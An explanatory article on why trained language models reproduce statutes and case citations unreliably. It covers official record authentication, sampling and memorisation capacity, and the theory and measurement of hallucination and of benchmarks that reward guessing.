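# Why trained models are unreliable stores of authoritative records

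## What an authoritative record is and how a model holds text

An authoritative record is a text whose exact wording, version and origin are fixed by an accountable body. Examples include a statute in force, a court opinion and a patient's chart. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text that include many such records, and people now ask them for the contents. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for the exact wording of Minnesota Statutes, section 3E.05, a short section that the state publishes online. The chatbot will usually return something that looks like a statute, and it may well be the right text. But a language model produces its answer differently from an official website, and without the website's guarantee that the wording is correct.

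### What the official source guarantees

The official text of the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Authentication of Official Electronic Record* is two sentences and 58 words long. It requires the official publisher of an electronic legal record to authenticate it by giving users a way to check that their copy is "unaltered from the official record". It is a convenient example because it concerns the difference between a text and a trustworthy copy of that text.

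Records managers work from an international standard, ISO 15489. Under ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the second edition of the standard's first part, a record is authoritative evidence when it has authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. A record is authentic if someone can show that it is what it purports to be, and that the purported author created or sent it at the purported time. It is reliable if readers can trust its contents as a full and accurate account of the facts. According to the Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record?*, a record has integrity when it is complete and unaltered and any authorised additions are traceable. A record is useable if people can find, retrieve and present it. Higgins (2007), in *ISO 15489*, gives the same four characteristics for the 2001 edition.

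ISO had mainly business records in mind. A reader of a statute also needs a stable address for the text and a way to tell which version is in force, because a section can have several genuine texts, only one of which is law on a given day. In October 2014, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2014) had a dated copy of the neighbouring section, 3E.06, at its own address. The copy carries a note that the section takes effect on January 1, 2015. Although the wording was already final, a lawyer who relied on it that autumn would have been wrong because the section was not yet in force.

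The Revisor's *Prototype for Authentication of Official Electronic Record and Pricing* (2012) describes one way for a state to prove that a copy is authentic. When the office publishes a PDF file, a program runs the whole file through a hash algorithm, SHA-256, to produce a short string called a message digest, which the office stores in a database. To check a copy, a user uploads it, and the system computes its digest and compares it with the stored one. If even one comma has changed, the digests differ and the system displays a message that the file is "NOT an authenticated PDF copy of this document". Under the Revisor's text of the *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2013), which includes section 3E.05, courts presume that an authenticated text is accurate, and anyone who contests its authenticity bears the burden of proof. The publisher must also preserve the record and keep it reasonably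 available to the public permanently.

These guarantees do not cover everything on a government website, and they are lost when text is copied. The American Association of Law Libraries (AALL) lists Minnesota's online rules as official and authenticated, but the online opinions of the state's appellate and supreme courts as neither. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) puts digital signatures on federal documents, and a signature stays valid as long as the file does not change. But a paragraph copied into a new document does not carry the signature with it. A language model's training text is copied in the same way, so even if every copy of section 3E.05 in it were perfect, the model would receive the words without the proof of their authenticity.

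### How a model produces the same text

Before a model processes the request, software splits it into *tokens*, the units the model works with, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. "3E.05" may become four or five tokens, none of which stands for the section by itself.

The model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, with fixed instructions for combining them. Developers produce the weights through training. They run the model over the training text, have it predict each next token, and after each prediction adjust the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the resulting strategies as inscrutable even to the developers. The finished model does not include the training text. Section 3E.05 remains only as the effect its occurrences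 had on the weights, mixed with the effects of everything else in the training text.

To answer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

$$p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is a list of numbers that the network computes from all the tokens so far, and $W$ and $b$ are weights that turn the list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*, and appends it to the text. It repeats the computation until the model produces a token that marks the end.

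Suppose the text so far reads "the record received by the user from the publisher is", and the model gives "unaltered" a probability of 90%, "identical" 6% and everything else the remaining 4%. (The figures are invented.) Sampling from these probabilities will depart from the official wording one time in ten. The model then predicts the next word from text that includes the wrong one, so "identical" will probably lead to "to" where the statute has "from". The sentence is still grammatical, so nothing in it shows the error. A setting called temperature controls how readily sampling picks tokens other than the most likely one. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which makes the answer repeatable but not necessarily correct, because if "identical" ranks first, the user gets it every time.

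The probability that a model reproduces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each word of section 3E.05 counts as one token and the model gives the official word a probability of 99% at every step, the chance of getting all 58 words right is about 56%. At 99.9% per word it rises to 94%, but for a section of a thousand words it falls to 37%. Models can recite some famous texts at length because training has pushed the probability of each word so close to 1 that sampling rarely picks a wrong word.

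No program in this loop searches for an entry under "3E.05" or reports that there is none. If a user asks for section 3E.50, which the 2013 act does not contain, the computation runs the same way. The probabilities still add up to 1, and some token still has the highest probability. *KScope* (2025), a framework for describing what models know, defines a model's knowledge of a question as a probability distribution over the possible answers. It classifies knowledge as "absent" when all the answers are equally likely, but even then the model has a distribution from which to sample an answer.

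Models sometimes decline to answer, but a refusal is also a run of tokens that the model generates because training made it probable in that context. The nearest thing to a "not found" signal is inside the network. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identifies patterns of internal activity in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it cannot. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" pattern in the smallest model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions. The model also refused a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the "known" pattern was strengthened. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

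Something similar seems to happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model studied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, and activity associated with a familiar name switches that default off. The model can then invent an answer when the name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. This looks like a problem for legal records, because "Minnesota Statutes" is a very familiar name and a nonexistent section number can differ from a real one by only a digit or two. Neither experiment used statutes, though, and recognizing a name is different from checking whether a record exists.

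### The model as a knowledge base

The idea of querying a model as a store of facts goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). The paper tested models on sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and measured how highly they ranked the right word. On one set of questions, Google's BERT-large ranked the right word in its top ten 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base that a purpose-built system had extracted from text. The result was striking for its time, but the test scored only single words, so it could not show whether a model holds a whole paragraph.

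Later work has weakened the comparison between models and databases. In a database, every query about a fact reads the same entry. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether this holds for models. The researchers tracked 230 simple facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, through 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false. If all the formats drew on one store, a model that could give a fact in one format should also give it in any other format it had already mastered. It failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases. A larger model failed in 50.3% of cases, or 33.5% under the strictest criterion for counting a fact as learned. Switching off small groups of components in a related model also cut its accuracy on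 a fact in one format by 29% to 89%, but barely affected its accuracy on the same fact in other formats.

The models can still hold many facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question at temperature 1. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The test for recall was stricter, requiring the model to answer four differently worded questions, two of which ran in reverse, from the object of the fact to its subject. Without intermediate reasoning, the same two models failed this test for 25% to 33% of the facts. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not give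 directly.

So how a user asks matters a good deal. If statutes behave like these facts, a model that can continue section 3E.05 from its opening words may still fail to name the section when a user pastes in the text. Recalling 58 words in order is also much harder than recalling a name or a date.

### Parametric memory and context

A model's *parametric memory* is what it can produce from its weights alone. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise counts only facts that a model retrieves without an external knowledge base. Researchers call a test *closed-book* when the model gets no documents and no search. The *context* is the text the model is given when it answers a question: the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, and any document that the user has pasted in or a search tool has fetched.

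*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ as $P(a \mid q)$ when the model answers from parametric memory, and as $P(a \mid q, d)$ when a document $d$ is in the context. The weights are the same in both cases. But if $d$ is the Revisor's page, the model can copy the official words, and the user can check the answer against them. Chatbots that search the web before they answer work in the second way, and a user who does not look for the source may not notice which kind of answer they received.

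A model still uses its parametric memory when it is given the document. It generates its copy token by token, and what it learned in training still shapes the probabilities. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026) trained models on text with the identities of people, places and organisations removed, so that the weights would hold fewer facts about them. When the documents supplied were imperfect, these models did up to 20% to 25% better, in relative terms, than standard ones. This suggests that standard models still rely partly on memory when they have a document to read.

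### Inexact recall, confabulation and drift

A model that answers from parametric memory can miss the official text in three ways, which call for different checks. The examples are invented.

*Inexact recall* means that the record exists and the model reproduces it with changes. For example, a user might ask for section 3E.05 and get both sentences, but with the publisher's duty to provide a method turned into an option because "may" has replaced "shall". Anyone can find the error by comparing the output with the official page. *Verbatim recall* is the opposite, a word-for-word reproduction from parametric memory.

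*Confabulation*, which many researchers call hallucination, is the production of a specific, plausible record or detail that is false. For example, a user asks for section 3E.15, but the chapter as enacted in 2013 ends at 3E.10. The model supplies a section on "Penalties for Unauthorized Alteration" anyway, including a fine of $1,000. The checker has no original to compare it with and must establish that none exists. This requires a complete official source, since a failed search is not enough.

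*Drift* is a growing departure from the official text. It can happen because the text changed, because the developer replaced or retrained the model, or because a model repeatedly rewrote the text. Suppose the legislature amends section 3E.05 next spring to require that the check be free of charge. A model whose training ended this year will still give the old 58 words exactly, though they are no longer the law. Comparing them with the current statute will show that something is wrong, but only the dated earlier version will show that the model's output was once correct.

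## Theory of how much text a model can store

Measurements of how much information weights can hold, compared with the size of German federal law, suggest that even a small commercial model has room for all of it. When a model recalls a statute inexactly, lack of room is therefore a less likely cause than lack of repetition, since most provisions occur too rarely in the training text for a model to store them completely.

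### Measuring storage in bits

The measurement starts from the probabilities that a model assigns to text. If the model gives a passage $x$ the probability $p(x)$, a suitable program can use the model to encode that passage in about

$$\ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

bits. This number is the passage's *codelength*. A passage with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a passage with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs.

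A short codelength for ordinary text does not prove that the model has stored that text. The model may predict a sentence in a statute well because it stored the sentence during training, or because it learned how statutes are usually worded. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, removed this ambiguity by training models on random strings of tokens. No rule predicts the next token of a random string, and one string carries no information about another, so any reduction in codelength must come from storage.

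In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement with strings of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits if the model holds no information about it. If the codelength after training is 104 bits, the model holds 600 bits of information about that string. They added up these savings over all the training strings, then repeated the run with larger sets until the total stopped growing. That maximum is the model's capacity. As a check, they scored 1,024 strings from outside the training set, and the saving was less than a quarter of a bit on each.

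Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues got 3.95 for a model with 2.2 million parameters, but only 3.04 when they trained it for a sixteenth as long. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) applied the same method to small models that had to memorise random answers to short equations, and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. The 3.6 figure is therefore a rough guide, because capacity depends on the task, the design of the model and the length of training.

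### Storing facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts instead of strings. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, university, employer and a few other attributes, and described them in English sentences. Each person's attributes carry about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The researchers then trained models of up to about half a billion parameters and counted only the bits in the facts, not in the wording.

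The result depended on the number of *exposures*, meaning occurrences of a fact in the training data. One pass through the data can supply many exposures if many documents repeat the fact. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit per parameter with 100.

The training text in these runs contained only useful facts, unlike text from the web. In a further experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described other invented people, so many that each hardly ever recurred. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. It took 1,000 exposures to bring capacity back to within a factor of 1.3 of the clean 100-exposure result. Filler that repeated the same few facts did no harm. Adding a special marker, similar to a web address, to the start of every useful passage cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.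 This is encouraging for official texts, which often come with a recognisable source, but only if the copies in the training data still include it.

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used real data, mainly a register of companies. They defined capacity as the largest set of facts that a model could recall with about 95% accuracy, and found that it grew in proportion to the model's size. From this relationship, they estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts, would take roughly 1,000 billion parameters, or about 67 per fact, and 100 passes through the data. The largest model used to fit this relationship had half a billion parameters, so the estimate is for a model about 2,000 times larger.

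Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that such straight lines reflect too little training and tuning. They gave their models up to 40,000 exposures per fact and searched widely for the best training settings. The number of facts a model could memorise perfectly then grew exponentially with its width (the length of the lists of numbers it computes with). If that held at scale, the Wikidata estimate would be far too high.

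However, the result leaves out the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every token. Each person or place in the experiment had its own token, so the table grew with the data and made up 99% of the parameters at the largest size. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Their largest dataset had only 49,920 facts, so the dispute about growth remains open. The figure of about 2 bits per parameter looks fairly reliable for facts repeated often enough in training.

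### Evidence from large models

All of these experiments trained models far smaller than commercial chatbots on random strings or simple tables, so none measured how much of a statute book a large model retains.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, infers a model's size from its answers to factual questions. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from widely known facts to the founding years of little-known institutions. Li ran it on 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters. The share of correct answers rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, and a straight line on this logarithmic scale accounted for 91% of the variation.

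Newer models of a given size did no better on these questions than older ones, although they reason much better. Li argues that this is because a model can compress a skill into a general method but has to store an arbitrary fact. For instance, specifying one founding year out of about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits in any model. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

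This supports the link between size and stored facts at commercial scale. It does not confirm the figures of 2 or 3.6 bits, because Li takes them from the earlier experiments. The method also gives only a rough estimate of a closed model's size. The 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it, and a model that refuses to answer will seem smaller than it is. The expected answers are also names or years, never paragraphs.

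### Would a body of law fit?

These figures allow a rough estimate of how large a model would have to be to hold German federal law. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on German law exams, used a copy of the official online collection from February 9, 2026, which contained 106,354 provisions in 5,936 law books.

The average length of a provision has to be assumed, and 1,000 characters seems reasonable. Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bundesrecht*, counted 107,788 sections in their own version of the collection, divided into 588,158 paragraphs, list items and similar units. An average of 1,000 characters would leave about 180 for each unit. A second assumption is that each character carries 2 bits of information, roughly what good compression software achieves on ordinary prose. The calculation is then:

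$$106{,}354 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 \approx 213 \text{ million bits}$$

$$\frac{213 \text{ million bits}}{3.6 \text{ bits per parameter}} \approx 59 \text{ million parameters}$$

The largest open models that Zubaer and colleagues tested have 685 billion parameters, so all of federal law would take up less than 0.01% of their capacity. If provisions were five times as long on average, they would need 295 million parameters, which is still less than 0.05%.

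US case law is much bigger. According to Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project*, the Harvard Law School Library digitised over 6.7 million cases on over 40 million pages. At an assumed 2,500 characters per page and the same 2 bits per character, that is 200 billion bits, or about 56 billion parameters. Counts vary with the method, and Free Law Project's *all the case law* (2024) reports nearly nine million decisions in the Harvard collection and nearly ten million in Free Law Project's collection, which includes Harvard's. If the extra decisions are similar in length, the larger collection would need about 62 billion parameters.

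The table repeats the calculation with the lower storage figures from the experiments on facts. Its last row divides the 1 bit stored at 100 exposures by 20 to account for the loss from filler.

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | Parameters for German federal law | Parameters for US case law (Harvard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 59 million | 56 billion |
| Facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 106 million | 100 billion |
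| Facts, 100 exposures | 1 | 213 million | 200 billion |
| Facts, 100 exposures among filler | 0.05 | 4.3 billion | 4,000 billion |

German federal law fits easily even in the worst case. US case law would fit in a large model under good conditions, though it would take up a noticeable share of the capacity. In the last row, it would need more parameters than any model in Li's test has. These estimates cover only capacity and assume that every provision and opinion gets at least 100 exposures, which is almost certainly untrue.

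Greater capacity does not remove errors in the training data. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that the case law text came from scans of 40,000 volumes, and that the software used to convert them to text made errors. Later processing corrected some of these. A model that memorised the dataset perfectly would reproduce the rest.

### Why rare provisions are stored only in part

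Because training reduces the prediction error over the whole training text, a passage that occurs a million times has about a million times as much influence as one that occurs once. Each exposure to a provision adjusts the weights slightly to make its wording more likely, and then millions of other passages adjust them again. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one type of fact and then on another, the second set overwrote much of the first. Their models could recall almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes through the data. Developers usually train a model on most of its text about once, so the number of exposures to a provision depends mostly on how many copies of it the training text contains.

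Most laws probably appear word for word only a few times in the training data. Zubaer and colleagues list the 100 provisions that appear in the most German court decisions, and all of them come from nine law books. Lawyers quote these provisions in textbooks, judgments and forum posts. A regulation on fertiliser labelling, for example, may exist only on the official website and a few copies of it. Commentary adds less than quotation does, because a paraphrase exposes the model to the rule but not to its official wording.

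Spare capacity does not ensure that a model memorises its training examples first. Song and Ye trained small models on a type of division that follows a simple rule. Some learned the rule without first memorising the examples, even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise them all. A model trained on statutes may similarly learn the usual wording of a penalty clause before it stores any particular clause. If so, it will use that wording to fill gaps in what it has stored.

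A model that has stored most of a text can still be very unlikely to reproduce it exactly. Suppose a provision contains 2,000 bits of information and training has stored 1,900 of them, or 95%. The remaining codelength is 100 bits, so the probability of sampling the exact text is $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. The codelength has to fall to one bit before the probability reaches one half. Always choosing the most likely token helps considerably, but the copy will still contain an error if a wrong token ranks first at any position.

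The missing bits are probably concentrated in the details that matter most to a lawyer. A model can predict stock phrases without having stored the provision, because they recur throughout the law, but it can't work out a deadline, a fine or the number of another section from the surrounding language. Darji and colleagues found at least one reference to another provision in 154,374 of their 588,158 units, about a quarter. Each reference is an arbitrary fact of the kind Li tested.

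Text that always appears in the same words poses a further difficulty. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when every invented person had only one fixed biography, models could memorise the biographies word for word but could answer almost no questions about them, even after extra training on question answering. Varying the wording of the biographies solved the problem. A statute has one official wording, so a request for a section by its number may fail in the same way. Commentaries and summaries will reduce the problem for well-known sections, but most of the fertiliser regulation has none.

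### Recovering the exact text

Language models can reproduce any text perfectly with the help of *lossless compression*, which shortens a file in a way that allows the original to be restored exactly. An encoding program goes through the official text token by token, gets the model's probabilities for the next token, and records just enough information to identify the one that actually comes next. In the earlier example, the model gave "unaltered" a probability of 90% and "identical" 6%. Recording the official word takes about 0.15 bits if it is "unaltered" and about 4 bits if it is "identical", because in that case the program has to correct the model's prediction.

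The total is the codelength from the start of this section. To restore the text, a decoding program runs the same model and uses the recorded bits to choose the official token at every step. It could restore the provision with 100 bits missing exactly, using the model and a 13-byte file.

A chatbot has the model but not the file. Where the recorded bits would have corrected the model's most likely word, the chatbot outputs that word or samples another. It cannot work out the corrections itself, because that requires the official text. The file would also work only with the weights that produced it, so a developer who updated the model would have to encode every provision again.

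Storing the corrections is therefore no easier than storing the law itself. Under the assumptions above, all of German federal law would take up about 106 megabytes as plain text, or 27 megabytes after ordinary compression without a language model.

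## Theory of why models invent missing records

A model that has stored only part of a provision fills the gaps with likely wording. If it has stored nothing about the record, the same procedure can produce a complete record that looks right but is false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that learning to predict text well makes some of these errors unavoidable until further training corrects them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to questions and answers. It also argues that further training often fails to correct the problem because most tests of language models reward guessing.

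### Arbitrary facts and calibration

Both papers concern *arbitrary facts*, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 is a systematic fact, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts.

In the formal definition, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of equally plausible answers and independently of every other question. The training text is assumed to be free of errors, containing only correct answers or statements that the answer is unknown. Real training text does contain errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the minimum set by their theory.

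The argument also requires the model to be *calibrated*, which means that its probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For language models, Kalai and colleagues use a weaker condition with a single cut-off. The miscalibration, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of real text to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above the cut-off.

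Suppose 60% of real statements lie above the cut-off but only 50% of the model's output does. Then $\delta$ is 10 percentage points, and the model would predict the training text better if it raised the probability of every statement above the cut-off by the same factor. Training adjusts the model to make improvements of this kind, so $\delta$ should be small by the end.

This applies to a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as a chatbot. Both papers reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities were close to the true frequencies, and reinforcement learning moved them further away. That supports the assumption, although choosing between four options is much simpler than writing a citation.

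### From classifying to generating

Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with a task that looks easier, telling true statements from false ones. The test for this second task mixes true statements, drawn as in the training text, with an equal number of false ones, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do the sorting. A program accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. The paper then proves that

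$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that the program sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements.

The program accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model generates each accepted falsehood at least that often. The model gives the true statements that the program rejects less probability than they have in real text. If the model is calibrated, the total probability of the accepted statements already matches real text, so the missing probability must go to rejected statements. When true statements are scarce, most of it goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because each half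 of the test counts for only half of the sorting errors.

A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones. The proof does not depend on next-word prediction or any particular network design, so changing the design does not prevent these errors if the model is still a calibrated predictor of text.

### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts, the training text provides an estimate of how often sorting must fail. The *singleton rate*, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and Vempala call such facts *monofacts*. Suppose someone removes one example at random and looks for its fact in the rest of the data. The search fails only if the fact appeared just once, so the singleton rate estimates how often the next example will be about something new. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited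 it to Alan Turing.

With $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\delta$ is again the miscalibration, and $m$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has. The term $2/m$ allows for lucky guesses, and the last term allows for random variation in the sampled training text.

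*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in revised form in *Nature* in 2026, gives the full proof in its supplement. The central step is to treat the correct answers to unseen questions as still undecided when training ends. This doesn't affect the result, because the model had no information about those answers. Any rule fixed by then for sorting true statements from false ones will, on average, misclassify half of the statements about unseen facts. If 20% of questions concern unseen facts, the rule misclassifies at least 10% of statements, and doubling this gives an error rate of about 20%.

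### An example with case citations

The citation 500 F.3d 200 refers to volume 500, page 200 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, which prints opinions of the US federal courts of appeals. As an invented example, suppose the training text contains 100 million statements that match a case with its citation, and a fifth of them concern a case that appears only once. Suppose also that users ask about each case in proportion to how often the training text mentions it, and that the model always answers.

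The series has about 1,000 volumes of roughly 1,000 pages, so there are about a million possible citations. The allowance for lucky guesses is then 0.0002 percentage points, and the allowance for sampling is about 1.5 points. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is

$$20\% - 0.0002\% - 1.5\% \approx 18.5\%$$

With a sample of 100 million statements, the model will give a false citation at least 18.5% of the time. If the sample had only one million, the allowance for sampling would rise to 11.8 percentage points, which would lower the guaranteed minimum error rate to 8.2%.

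The errors in the theorem fall on cases that the training text never mentions, not on those it mentions once. The once-seen cases only serve to estimate how many unmentioned cases there are. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses at random for the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the minimum, yet it would make no mistakes if users asked only about cases in its training text.

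Real models would probably do worse, because they usually need many exposures to a fact before they can recall it. A chatbot that always answered would probably also get most of the cases it had seen only once wrong, so its error rate would be well above a fifth.

The example also assumes that every case exists. If a user asks for the citation of a case that no court decided, any citation the model gives will be false. Kalai and Vempala leave such questions out of their proof, but note that a fabricated prompt can make a model more likely to invent an answer.

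### Why a page number is arbitrary and a principle is not

An opinion's starting page depends on how many pages of other opinions the publisher printed before it in the volume, so the facts and reasoning of the case don't predict it. The volume is easier to predict because publishers number volumes in order, and a model that knows the year of a decision can narrow the choice. But if 30 volumes remain, there are still about 30,000 possible citations, and the allowance for lucky guesses stays below 0.01 percentage points.

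A legal principle, such as the rule that a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, is closer to a systematic fact. Courts restate it in many opinions and in different words, and it fits with other rules of contract law. A model can learn the principle as a pattern, so it can state the law correctly and still attach an invented citation. The correct statement of law makes the invented citation harder to notice.

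Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases, but they doubt that the theorem's account of singletons explains invented references to books and articles. Authors, universities and indexes all repeat such references, so few should appear only once in a large training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause.

Their doubt seems right for leading cases, which later courts cite often. It is less convincing for an unremarkable appeal that no later court discusses. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which may turn some repeated citations into singletons. Neither paper counts singletons among case citations, so the 20% in the example could be far too high or too low. Measured error rates, which a later section covers, are better evidence of how often models invent citations.

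### Why tests reward guessing

The bound applies to base models. Chatbots go through further training, called *post-training*, which often aims to reduce false answers. The simplest way to do this is to have the model answer "I don't know". In the example, a model could memorise the cases it has seen and give that answer for all the others. It would make no errors, which the theorem allows because the model would no longer be calibrated. It would produce "I don't know" 20% of the time, although that answer never appears in the training text. This makes $\delta$ equal to 20 points, and the bound falls to zero.

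Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a system with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and a default reply of "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But chatbots do not reliably abstain even on request. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

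Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but it may still score "I don't know" below an answer with some false details.

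OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher if only correct answers count, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer one. The last two columns of the table show the scores with a penalty for each wrong answer, and the last row adds an imaginary model that never answers.

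| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −651 |
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the ranking of the two real models reverses, and the model that never answers beats both. The comparison shows how much a ranking by accuracy can hide, but it does not prove that scoring made o4-mini guess, because the models differ in many other ways. Both are 2025 models, and the best models of 2026 abstain in very different proportions.

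Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a penalty in the instructions for each question. A model would read that it should answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, because a mistake costs 9 points. In general, for a confidence threshold $t$ the penalty is $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A lawyer looking for a citation and a student playing a quiz could set different thresholds, and one model could serve both if it adjusted its answers accordingly. The researchers call this ability *behavioral calibration*. Anyone can check it by comparing a model's correct and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

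The *Nature* article includes an experiment on instructions of this kind. Its code, *Reproducing the experiments*, runs all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on four leading models under several instructions about abstaining. Each model stays the same while the instructions change, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The incentive argument also applies to models that can search for a source. If the search fails, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

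### Simulations

Measuring a commercial model's calibration over whole statements is impractical because the same fact can be phrased in so many ways. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore tested the theory on small models and artificial data. They began with models that choose each item from the one before it, trained on 10,000 entries listing a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often entries repeated. As the rate increased, the share of generated entries that were false rose almost in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

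The error rate rose with the singleton rate, which agrees with the theorem, but the slope was only about a half. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. The singleton rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of a model's actual error rate.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. In one experiment, they trained Google's small language model T5-small on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. This supports the claim that reducing a model's calibration can reduce hallucination. But the method did not work consistently across models. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition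 increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

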